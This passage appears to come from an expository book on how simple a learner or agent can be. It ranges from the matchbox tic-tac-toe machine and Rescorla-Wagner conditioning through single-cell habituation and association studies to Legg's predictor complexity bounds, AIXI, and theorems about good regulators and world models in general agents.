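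Accounts differ on how many boxes the machine needs. Michie gives 287 positions, but in *Machine Learning Explained* the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts 304, and a hand count gives the same number. Before the machine's second move, the board holds one nought and one cross, which can stand in 9 × 8 = 72 ways. Before its third move there are two of each, in 756 possible arrangements. Before its fourth there are three of each, in 1,680 arrangements, but somebody has already won in 308 of them, leaving 1,372. Adding the empty board makes 2,201 positions. Treating rotations and mirror images as the same position reduces the four totals to 1, 12, 108 and 183, which add up to 304. Michie's figure is 17 lower, and Brooks counts 17 positions in which the opponent threatens two lines at once and the machine can block only one. Perhaps Michie left out games that were already lost, but this is a guess.

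Michie played the first tournament himself, 220 games over two days. Gardner (1962) reported in *How to build a game-learning machine* that Michie won easily at first, but that the machine drew consistently after the twentieth game. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound moves, which worked until the machine learned to deal with them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

Brooks got worse results when he simulated the machine. He trained it for 4,000 games against one of three opponents, then stopped the learning and tested it against all three. One opponent moved at random, one played perfectly, and one played perfectly except that it moved at random a quarter of the time. He also tested a player that didn't learn but followed two fixed rules. It completed a line if it could, and otherwise blocked the opponent's line. If it could do neither, it moved at random. The table gives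 the percentages of wins, draws and losses.

| Training | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against 25% random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random opponent | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect opponent | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| 25% random opponent | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
| No learning, two fixed rules | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

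The machine clearly learns, but what it learns depends on its opponent. Against a perfect opponent it learns to draw every time, usually within about 200 games, but it never wins, so it is poor at exploiting mistakes. Brooks suspects that Michie trained his machine with carefully chosen games and then played loosely against it. Michie found that learning from random play was slow, because a random opponent leads the machine through far more positions than an expert does. His computer version never became infallible against random play. He thought the rewards were too large, which made the program form strong preferences too early and left it unable to unlearn them.

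A player that follows the two fixed rules does as well against a random opponent as the matchbox machine does after 4,000 training games against one, so good play doesn't prove that a player has learned. The fixed-rule player is exactly as good in its first game as in its last, while the matchbox machine starts by playing randomly and improves.

Gardner designed a smaller learner for readers who didn't want to collect 300 matchboxes. It played a game with three pawns a side on a nine-square board and needed only 24 boxes, with one bead for each legal move. The operator didn't reward wins, but after a loss took away the bead for the machine's last move. In Gardner's sample run, the machine lost 11 games and played perfectly after the thirty-sixth, by which time the operator had removed only 11 beads.

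These machines fit the continuity view well, since they learn by a very short rule. They also blur one of the boundaries Kagan and colleagues drew, which separates systems that have memory but fixed rules from systems that revise their own rules. MENACE belongs to the first group if its beads count as memory, because it follows one fixed rule for adding and removing them, but it belongs to the second if the beads count as its rules of play, because it revises them after every game.

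Brooks doubts that this is a small version of what a child does when learning the game. A child who understands "three in a row" can apply it to any row, column or diagonal. MENACE lacks this concept and stores what it learns about each position in a separate box, so learning to complete a diagonal in one position has no effect on any other. Michie had to work out in advance which positions were rotations of each other, and a person had to tell the machine whether it had won. More boxes would let it play a larger game, but applying a lesson from one box to another would require a different way of storing what it learns.

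### Learning from surprise

Michie soon saw a weakness in his scoring, which gave a draw the same reward whether the machine usually lost or usually won. He changed the computer program to compare each result with a weighted average of earlier ones. A draw then counted as a success after a run of defeats and as a failure after a run of victories.

Psychologists reached a similar idea through experiments on animals. In Pavlovian conditioning an animal repeatedly meets a signal, such as a tone, followed by something that matters to it, such as food or an electric shock, until it responds to the signal alone. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed that the animal learns in proportion to its surprise. For a single signal their rule is

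V ← V + α(λ − V).

V is the strength of the association between the signal and the outcome. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old V. λ is the strength that the outcome can support, which is 1 if the food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The difference in brackets is the surprise, or prediction error.

With α = 0.3 and λ = 1, V rises from 0 to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over three trials, because each trial closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap. If the food then stops, λ is 0 and V falls to 0.46 and 0.32 over the next two. Like a thermostat, the rule calculates an error and reduces it, but it corrects a stored number that affects later behaviour rather than the temperature of a room.

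In the version for several signals, all the signals present on a trial share a single prediction error, λ minus the sum of their strengths. This explains a finding called blocking. The psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then presented the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. When he later tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it, although it had come before a shock many times. Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start did fear the light.

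Suppose a rat has ten trials with the noise alone. The noise then has a strength of 0.97, so when the light is added, the prediction error is only 0.03. The two signals share this error, and the light's strength never rises above about 0.014, however long the training continues. A rat that begins with both signals has an error of 1 on the first trial. The strength of each signal rises to 0.30 after that trial and 0.42 after the second, then approaches 0.50. If each signal had its own error, as in some earlier theories, the light would reach 0.66 after three trials, whatever the rat had learned about the noise.

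*The Rescorla-Wagner Model*, a programming tutorial, reproduces blocking with a function whose working part is four lines long, even though blocking might look like the result of an animal deciding it already has an explanation for the shock. The tutorial splits α into two factors of 0.3, one for the signal and one for the outcome, which makes learning slower but leaves the pattern the same.

Real rats may show blocking for another reason. *Kamin's Blocking Effect* describes theories in which an animal stops learning about a signal if nothing surprising follows it. On these theories the light becomes harder to learn about, whereas Rescorla and Wagner held that the rat learns less from the shock once it expects it. The shared-error rule predicts blocking on the very first trial with both signals, but the other theories don't, because an animal can't lose interest in the light until it has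 seen that nothing surprising follows it. Both explanations need only a few stored numbers and a short rule, so a simple program could produce blocking under either one.

A single number, however, leaves out some of the animal's history. A response that has died away often partly returns after the animal has rested. V is close to 0 both for a tone the animal has never heard and for one it learned about and then unlearned, so the rule treats them the same. Adding another stored variable could fix this, but it would make the program slightly longer.

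### Habituation in single cells

Living cells can store state in many ways. For example, the level of a protein can stay high after the event that raised it has ended, and *Cognition spaces* points out that small networks of molecules can have memory even outside a cell. Whether cells learn therefore depends on how they use this capacity and on the kind of learning in question.

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus fades. A program can do it with one variable that rises with each stimulus, slowly decays, and reduces the response. Experimenters have to distinguish habituation from tiredness in cells. A cell that still reacts to a stronger or different stimulus hasn't simply run out of energy.

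*Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal that lives in ponds, passes this test. It contracts into a ball when jolted, but eventually stops contracting if the same jolt is repeated, while still responding to harder jolts. In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) used an automated device to deliver jolts of a known force and followed individual cells. They found that each cell switched abruptly from a high probability of contracting to a low one. Different cells switched at different times, so the average over many cells fell smoothly, consistent with the gradual decline that earlier studies had reported.

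This result complicates the dispute between the threshold and continuity views. A single cell's learning changed suddenly, and the researchers could describe the process behind the change with a two-state model. Sudden change is therefore not evidence of great complexity, although large neural networks can also change suddenly during training. Individuals may also change suddenly even when their average changes smoothly.

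Slime moulds habituate too. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made it cross a bridge to reach food. The bridge contained harmless amounts of quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. At first the slime moulds crossed slowly, but after several days they crossed about as fast as slime moulds on a plain bridge. After two days without the substance, they crossed slowly again. Slime moulds that had habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they hadn't just become less sensitive to everything.

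Few biologists now deny that single cells habituate. *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues, 2024) shows that small circuits of reacting molecules can reproduce several standard features of habituation.

### The dispute over association

Association is harder to demonstrate. An animal or cell has learned an association between two events if its response to one depends on the two having occurred together earlier. It isn't enough to show that it responds differently after experiencing both, because shocks might make it more sensitive to everything, or food might leave traces in the water.

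The American psychologist Beatrice Gelber ran the best-known experiments on *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. In 1952 she reported lowering a platinum wire into a small dish of paramecia about forty times, with bacteria on the wire every third time. She then lowered a clean wire and counted the cells that gathered on it. More cells gathered than in dishes where she had previously used only a clean wire or no wire. Gelber concluded that the paramecia had learned to associate the wire with food.

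Donald Jensen objected in 1957 that the wire had left bacteria behind. Paramecia gather where there is food, so they could have crowded in the middle of the dish without having learned anything about the wire. Gelber's two comparison groups couldn't rule this out, because neither had received bacteria on the wire. A year later Katz and Deterline reported that the effect disappeared when they stirred the liquid before the test. Gelber defended her conclusion, but most researchers came to believe that single cells can habituate but cannot learn associations.

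In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) reviewed Gelber's experiments on paramecia, the criticisms of them and later work. They argued that the criticisms allow other interpretations and that scientists had dismissed Gelber too quickly. In one of the later studies, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) paired a vibration with an electric shock and reported that paramecia began to react to the vibration alone. This design avoids Jensen's objection, because a shock leaves no food in the water.

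The re-examination makes Gelber's conclusion worth taking seriously again, but doesn't establish it. A more convincing test would use two groups of paramecia. One would get bacteria on the wire, and the other would get the same number of wires and the same amount of bacteria, but at separate times. The experimenter would then move both groups into fresh liquid and test them with a clean wire. If only the first group gathered on it, leftover food couldn't explain the result.

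A program for association can be as short as one for habituation. Let A be food, which always produces a response, and B a wire, which at first produces none. Let M be a single bit that starts at 0 and becomes 1 if A and B ever occur together. The program responds if A is present, or if B is present and M is 1. After one pairing, it responds to B alone. So if association turns out to be rare in single cells, program length will not be the reason. Cells may lack a molecular link between the two signals or have little use for one.

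### Memory in kidney cells, gene networks and fungi

In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for a different feature of learning in ordinary human cells. People and animals generally remember better if they spread out their practice than if they do it all at once. The researchers used two laboratory cell lines, one derived from kidney cells, which they had altered to produce a light-emitting protein when CREB, a protein involved in forming memories in nerve cells, was active. In place of practice, the cells received short pulses of chemicals that set off some of the signals that nerve cells use in learning.

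Four three-minute pulses, separated by ten-minute gaps, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than a single twelve-minute pulse. The total exposure was the same, so the difference came from the timing. The spaced pulses also activated CREB and another signalling protein, ERK, more strongly, and the effect disappeared when the researchers blocked either protein.

The experiment shows that chemical reactions inside a single cell can produce a feature of memory that psychologists had studied in whole animals. "Memory" fits the result better than "learning", because the kidney cells didn't get better at a task or associate one event with another. Their glow is only a laboratory measurement, so a change in it doesn't show that they improved at anything.

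Levin's group also tested even smaller systems, models of gene networks, in which genes switch each other on and off through the proteins they produce. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory* (2021), Biswas, Manicka and colleagues tested whether such models could be conditioned as Pavlov conditioned dogs. They looked for one gene that turned on a response and another that didn't. They activated both together for a while, let the network settle, and then activated only the second. In some networks, the second gene now turned on the response. The wiring and equations stayed the same, but the training had moved the network from one stable pattern of activity to another, much as switching on M does in the three-letter program above.

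In later work from the group, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) measured how such training affects a network's causal emergence, which is roughly how much information the whole network carries about its own future beyond what its separate parts carry. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, they reported that it more than doubled on average after training. These studies are simulations, so they show that networks of this kind can store associations but not that cells do so in a body. A rise in causal emergence is also a change in how integrated the network's activity is, and linking that to anything like agency would take a further argument.

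If a gene network has a memory because it stays in a new state, a bent branch might have one too, since it keeps a trace of the weight that bent it. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, excludes the branch because she counts a trace as a memory only if the system uses it to keep itself alive, and the bend does nothing for the tree. She argues that fungi meet this standard. Their networks of threads grow back towards places where they found food, even after being moved, and exposure to stress can leave cells prepared for more of it over several cell divisions.

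Šekrst allows memory to come in degrees, but her standard also requires a certain kind of organisation. It would exclude the glow of the kidney cells, which has no role in keeping them alive, and the matchbox machine, because no arrangement of beads affects whether the boxes survive. The machine does learn by the definition used here, because its play improves through experience. Someone who applies Šekrst's standard can accept every result in Brooks's table and still say that the machine remembers nothing, so more experiments on matchboxes wouldn't settle the disagreement.

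### Unlimited associative learning

Some researchers accept that learning begins at a very low level of complexity, but place an important threshold between simpler and more complex kinds of learning. The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka make the most developed argument of this kind in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They distinguish limited associative learning, in which an animal links simple signals and actions, from unlimited associative learning, in which it can learn about more combinations of signals and actions than it could exhaust in its lifetime. They believe that unlimited associative learning marks the evolutionary transition to consciousness, by which they mean having experiences at all. They find it in most vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, including octopuses, and suggest that it first appeared around the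 time of the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago.

The ability has several components. The animal can learn the value of a compound pattern as distinct from the value of its parts, even when the pattern is new to it and triggers no reflex. It can link a signal to an outcome that comes after a gap (trace conditioning) and use something it has learned as the basis for learning something else (second-order conditioning). It can also quickly change the value it attaches to a signal when circumstances change.

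Short programs already do several of these things, and trace conditioning is the easiest. MENACE may make its opening move several turns before it wins or loses, but the open boxes keep a record of its moves until the game ends. A program can keep a similar record with a variable that is set to 1 when a signal occurs and then decays slowly.

Second-order conditioning requires a small addition to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose a tone already predicts food and has a strength of 1, and a light now comes before the tone, with no food. The rule wrongly lowers the light's strength from 0 to −0.3, because food is predicted but doesn't come, giving an error of −1. If the program instead uses the tone's own value as the light's outcome, the light's strength rises from 0 to 0.3. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020) develop a fuller version of this idea for animals. Their model has one equation for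 the value of responding to a stimulus in a particular way, another for the value of the stimulus itself, and a third that turns values into choices. It reproduces higher-order conditioning and many findings about how animals learn to act for rewards.

Programs vary in how fast they revise a value. With α at 0.3, the Rescorla-Wagner rule loses about two thirds of an association in three trials. MENACE can be far slower because its rewards accumulate. In Brooks's simulations, a single move sometimes had 6,500 beads after 4,000 games. Each loss removes only one bead, so a thousand losses in a row would still leave 5,500.

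Compound patterns are the main difficulty. Suppose a tone or a light alone signals food, but the two together signal no food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't learn this with only one strength for the tone and one for the light, because each would have to be 1 while their sum was 0. Adding a third strength of −2 for the combination solves the problem. But twenty features can form 1,048,575 combinations, and a program that stored a strength for each would need a large memory and would have to learn each one separately.

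MENACE is the extreme case of this approach. Each of its boxes represents a whole board, so it can learn compound patterns but can't apply what it learns in one position to another. The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule applies what it has learned about the tone wherever the tone occurs, but it can't learn that the combination has a special meaning. Unlimited associative learning requires an animal both to learn combinations and to apply what it learns elsewhere, with patterns it has never met. A short learning program that adjusts a large network can do much of this, but that doesn't settle how complex a fully general learner has to be. Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument therefore depends more on the learning being unlimited than on its separate components.

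In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020), Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka base their argument on both behaviour and eight features that they think a conscious system has. Such a system makes information widely available within itself, binds separate properties into wholes, attends to some things and excludes others, has states that are about something, and holds information together over time. It also evaluates what happens to it, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from the rest of the world. They argue that in animals unlimited associative learning needs all eight features working together, so finding this learning is evidence for the features.

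Programs can also imitate some of these features separately. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a neural network with fewer than 100,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict a signal with several channels. The network's own actions altered one of the channels. In a comparison network, noise with matching statistics replaced those actions. Part of the training signal pushed both networks to keep a readable record of whether an action was under way, and this record became 95.3 per cent accurate in the first network and 91.9 per cent in the comparison network. Ye then removed that part of the training signal, froze the parameters and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy stayed at 94.9 per cent in the first network but fell to 53.9 per cent, close to chance, in the comparison network.

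The first network kept the record because it helped with prediction, which is at least a beginning of a distinction between self and world. But the record was limited. In another experiment, a readout from the network recognised only 12.3 per cent of the moments just after an action had ended, and Ye had to add an input carrying a trace of recent actions. These are one independent researcher's simulations, and Ye does not claim that the network is conscious.

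Ginsburg and Jablonka answer such examples by saying that they propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness, not as what consciousness consists of. Smoke is a good marker of fire in a forest, even though a machine can make smoke in a theatre. They argue that in evolved animals, only an integrated system with all eight features produces the whole set of learning abilities. An engineer could build a program that passed each learning test with a separate device, but this would not be evidence either way about whether the marker works for animals.

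The answer is fair, but it places the threshold in the organisation behind the learning, and the learning tests can reveal that threshold only in creatures with a suitable evolutionary history. An unfamiliar kind of system, such as a program, could pass every test without settling the question. The proposal is therefore closer to the organisational view than its emphasis on learning suggests, though it requires a much richer organisation than that of a bacterium keeping itself alive.

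The proposal that unlimited associative learning is a marker of consciousness can at least be tested in humans. If this learning depends on conscious experience, people should be unable to learn in these ways from signals they don't consciously perceive. An experimenter can show a picture so briefly, followed immediately by another, that people report not seeing it, and then check what they have learned from it. If they could reliably learn new compound patterns, bridge gaps in time and build one association on another from such pictures, that would be evidence against the marker. If they learned only simple links, that would support it, but it would not show that the same boundary holds in an octopus or a bee.

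## How complex a general learner must be

The matchbox machine learns only one game, and a single-celled pond animal that stops flinching at a repeated jolt has learned very little. Short programs and single cells can learn something, but a learner that can learn almost anything may have to be complex. Mathematicians have answered this question exactly for one idealised kind of learning, in which a program must predict a sequence of digits.

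### The sequence that defeats a predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg worked out how long a general learning program has to be. His predictors are programs that read the first digits of an endless sequence of ones and zeros and guess the next. A predictor learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and considered only computable sequences, those that some program can print.

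Very short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million coin tosses come first. But for every predictor there is also a computable sequence that it never learns. Legg constructs this sequence by making each digit the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier digits.

Suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The recipe makes each digit the opposite of the guess. The predictor first guesses 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the third digit is 1. The sequence continues 101010..., which is easy to predict, but this predictor gets every digit wrong. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the recipe can always choose the digit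 that the predictor is less likely to guess.

The recipe adds only a few lines of code to the predictor. If p is the predictor, ω is the sequence that defeats it and K is program length, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the predictor. Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a program length of n or less. It doesn't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n, and therefore

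K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

Legg also showed that a predictor of roughly this length is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the digits so far. Some of these programs stop printing, and no general method can identify them in advance, so the predictor could wait forever for their next digit. Legg therefore built in the number of programs that never stop printing. This number takes about n bits to write down, which is nearly all of the predictor's length. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

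This is a minimum complexity for learning, but it gives the threshold view little support. The minimum rises with n, by about one bit for each extra bit in the sequences, and learning doesn't begin at any particular value. A predictor that handles every sequence of up to 1,000 bits is only slightly longer than one that handles every sequence of up to 999. The scale has no upper limit either, since every predictor fails on some sequence.

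There is a definite limit to how powerful a predictor a program can be proved to be. Suppose a consistent set of axioms allowed a proof, for some very large n, that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A search program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one like this, and then print the predictor. The search program would need to contain only the axioms, the search procedure and the number n, which can be written in about log₂ n bits. A program little longer than log₂ n bits could therefore produce the predictor, but any program that produces such a predictor must be at least about n bits long. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

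Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the limit comes at an n of around 1,000. More powerful predictors exist, and someone might even build one, but nobody could prove from those axioms that it was that powerful. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Trading program length for computation

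The sequences responsible for these results are extremely slow to compute. Legg described one short predictor, of fixed length, that learns every sequence a program can print, even if printing the first n digits takes up to 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then takes the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches those digits, and predicts the digit that program prints next. The sequence that defeats the predictor takes longer than 2ⁿ steps, because printing that sequence requires running the predictor.

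So for any sequence that an ordinary computer could actually print, Legg's minimum is at most the length of this one short program. But the predictor is very slow. After 20 digits, it runs about two million programs for two million steps each, or roughly four trillion steps for a single guess. If the shortest fast program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor doesn't try it until after 1,000 digits, and by then the number of steps per guess has 603 digits.

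Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, has a short definition and covers every computable sequence. It gives every string of digits x a weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted chance that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Shorter programs count for more. If x is 0101010101, a program that repeats "01" forever prints a 0 next, while another might print the same ten digits and then only ones. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight.

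Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action with AIXI, an ideal agent whose mathematical definition also fits on about one line. AIXI considers every program that could produce its observations, weights each by its length in the same way, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run either of them. Calculating M(x) exactly would mean knowing which programs will eventually print x, and some programs run for ever without printing another digit. Running more programs for longer gives an approximation of M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far off it still is. This is also why Legg's recipe doesn't defeat Solomonoff induction. The recipe has to run the predictor to find its guesses, and because no computer can do that, the opposite sequence isn't computable.

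Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It limits programs to l bits in length and t steps of running time, so choosing each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. With a limit of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times the running time allowed to a single program.

Storing results can save computation. Legg's predictor for fast sequences starts from scratch at every digit. It could avoid much of this computation by storing every program that had matched so far and the point each had reached, but it would need a vast memory.

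| Learner | Program length | Work for each guess or move | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Short definition | No finite amount is enough | The digits so far |
| Legg's predictor for fast sequences | Short and fixed | About 4ⁿ steps after n digits | The digits so far |
| Legg's predictor for all sequences up to complexity n | About n bits | Finite, but may be enormous | The digits so far |
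| Matchbox machine | Short | One shake of a box | About 300 boxes of beads |

The matchbox machine is short and fast because it isn't general and it stores what it has learned in its boxes. A large neural network is much more general, and its training program can also be short, but training takes a lot of computation and produces many adjusted numbers. None of these learners is general, short and fast without a large store of learned state. Program length is therefore a worse place to look for a minimum complexity for general learning than computation or memory, although Legg's theorems don't set a minimum for either.

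### Does a regulator need a model?

If a practical learner has to store a lot, it matters what the stored information is about. In 1970 W. Ross Ashby, who had built the homeostat, and Roger Conant published a theorem about systems that control their surroundings, in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

A thermostat looks like a counterexample to the theorem, because it contains no apparent prediction or description of the house. Defenders of the theorem reply that the model is implicit in the wiring, which suits a house where closing the switch brings warmth. But the device would be the same if the switch turned on an air conditioner instead, so the knowledge that closing the switch warms the room belongs to the people who installed it.

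The theorem proves much less than its title claims. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that sees the full state of a system and chooses a response. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and the best regulators make that outcome as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) gives the theorem's conclusion as that the simplest of these best regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, this means it gives one fixed response to each state of the system, though several states can share a response. A basic thermostat qualifies, because it always turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

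Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that this applies only to good regulators that aren't needlessly complicated. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the response could be the same in every state. They don't regard a fixed set of responses as meaningful evidence of a model, which seems right.

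Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that does cover every good regulator. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them when its sensor readings change. The belief the observer assigns to each internal state is the list of outside conditions that can occur together with that state while regulation is succeeding.

Suppose a thermostat switches its heater on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C, and the room's temperature changes by at most 0.1°C between readings. The temperature is then between 19.4 and 20.5°C while the heater is on, and between 19.5 and 20.6°C while it is off. An observer can treat these two ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, which will be correct as long as the equipment works. But the ranges are nearly identical, so the thermostat has a model only in a very weak sense.

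A doorstop has even less, with only a single internal state, so its one "belief", that the door is in a position where it will stay open, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They expect many systems to fall between the two. They also say the observer has to choose where the system ends, what its goal is and how to interpret its states, which puts the theorem close to the observer-relative view. Since even a doorstop has a model by this standard, we can't use the theorem to find where models begin.

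### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result by requiring that their agents be able to pursue a great many goals, whereas a thermostat has one. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators and learned simulators among its meanings. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

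They assume a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that never change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state of the world and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

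The theorem states that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an optimal agent and a transition with a 50% chance of happening, this guarantees an error of at most 0.1 at a depth of 51, and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent with only half the best possible chance of success needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

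The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and we want to find this number from the robot's behaviour alone. The robot meets its goal if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most k times in 20 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than k times. A good agent chooses the more likely option. When k is 5, "more than 5" has a 58 per cent chance, so the robot presses blue. When k is 6, "at most 6" has a 61 per cent chance, so it presses red. The switch at 6 out of 20 shows that the probability is close to 0.3.

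This argument does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. To open the door on the next step, such an agent needs to know only whether pushing or kicking is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 30 and 40 per cent or 80 and 90 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind need not provide any information about the size of any single probability. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is equally good, whatever the probabilities are. The longer goals in the proof also require an agent to compare different numbers of successes, so it needs to know roughly how large the probabilities are.

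Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because they did well on average. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an existing model can be recovered from an agent's choices. It doesn't show whether a learner designed without a model would form one.

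The theorem covers any agent that is good enough, however it was designed. Richens and colleagues contrast it with Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in their sense, even though looking up an entry involves no planning.

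### A threshold in tasks

The theorem marks a boundary between kinds of task rather than levels of complexity. An agent can meet immediate goals without a world model, but it needs one to meet a wide enough range of longer goals. Beyond this boundary, the required accuracy of the model rises gradually with the depth of the goals. At a depth of 3, the error bound for an even chance is 0.5, which is no better than guessing one half without watching the agent, and the bound shrinks smoothly as depth increases.

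How complex the agent has to be depends on its world. If the world is a single door, open or shut, that the agent can only push or pull, four probabilities describe it completely, and a very short program could pursue every possible goal. The 20-state world has up to 500 nonzero probabilities, but the program doesn't have to start with them, because it can learn them by trying things out. The extra complexity in Legg's most demanding predictors, by contrast, is information that a predictor can't learn by watching the sequence.

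Several papers from 2026 test how much the result depends on its assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternatives. With the sticky door, a good agent would rather aim for three failures in a row (34 per cent likely) than one success (30 per cent), but would choose one success over four failures in a row (24 per cent). These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

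Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't fully see their surroundings is less convincing as a claim about what agents must know. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent might not need to know the world. Moving at random is also an ideal strategy in his proof because slowness carries no penalty, and he says the result might fail if it did.

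Two other papers look for the required knowledge inside the agent. Richens and colleagues recover the model by giving the agent different goals, but in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) nobody tells the agent which task it faces. It sees only its own history, so any knowledge of the world must be in its memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good average performance on a family of prediction tasks instead of competence at every goal, and finds that the agent must also have an internal state that carries predictions in this case.

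The most serious challenge is to the idea of a general agent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, its failure rate will exceed any limit below 100 per cent on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses multiply, so an agent that is 99 per cent as good as possible at one step has 37 per cent of the best possible chance of succeeding 100 times in a row, and less than 1 per cent of the best possible chance of succeeding 500 times in a row.

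Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. Their procedure needs the transition's true probability as an input, so testers can use it to check an agent's knowledge of a world they already understand, but not to learn about an unknown one. It suits agents whose competence is uneven, such as a robot that knows almost exactly how often a door sticks but has no useful model of the stairs behind it.

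## Arguments that minds begin at a critical level of complexity

Learning does not begin at Legg's minimum length for a general predictor. Other writers have argued that above a critical level of complexity, something happens that never happens below it. The best-known arguments come from the mathematicians John von Neumann and Alan Turing, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Von Neumann was writing about machines that build machines and Turing about how one idea leads to others, so neither was directly discussing agency.

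### Machines that build machines

Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Yet a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, as well as the equipment to read and follow that description, so the builder should always be more complicated than what it builds.

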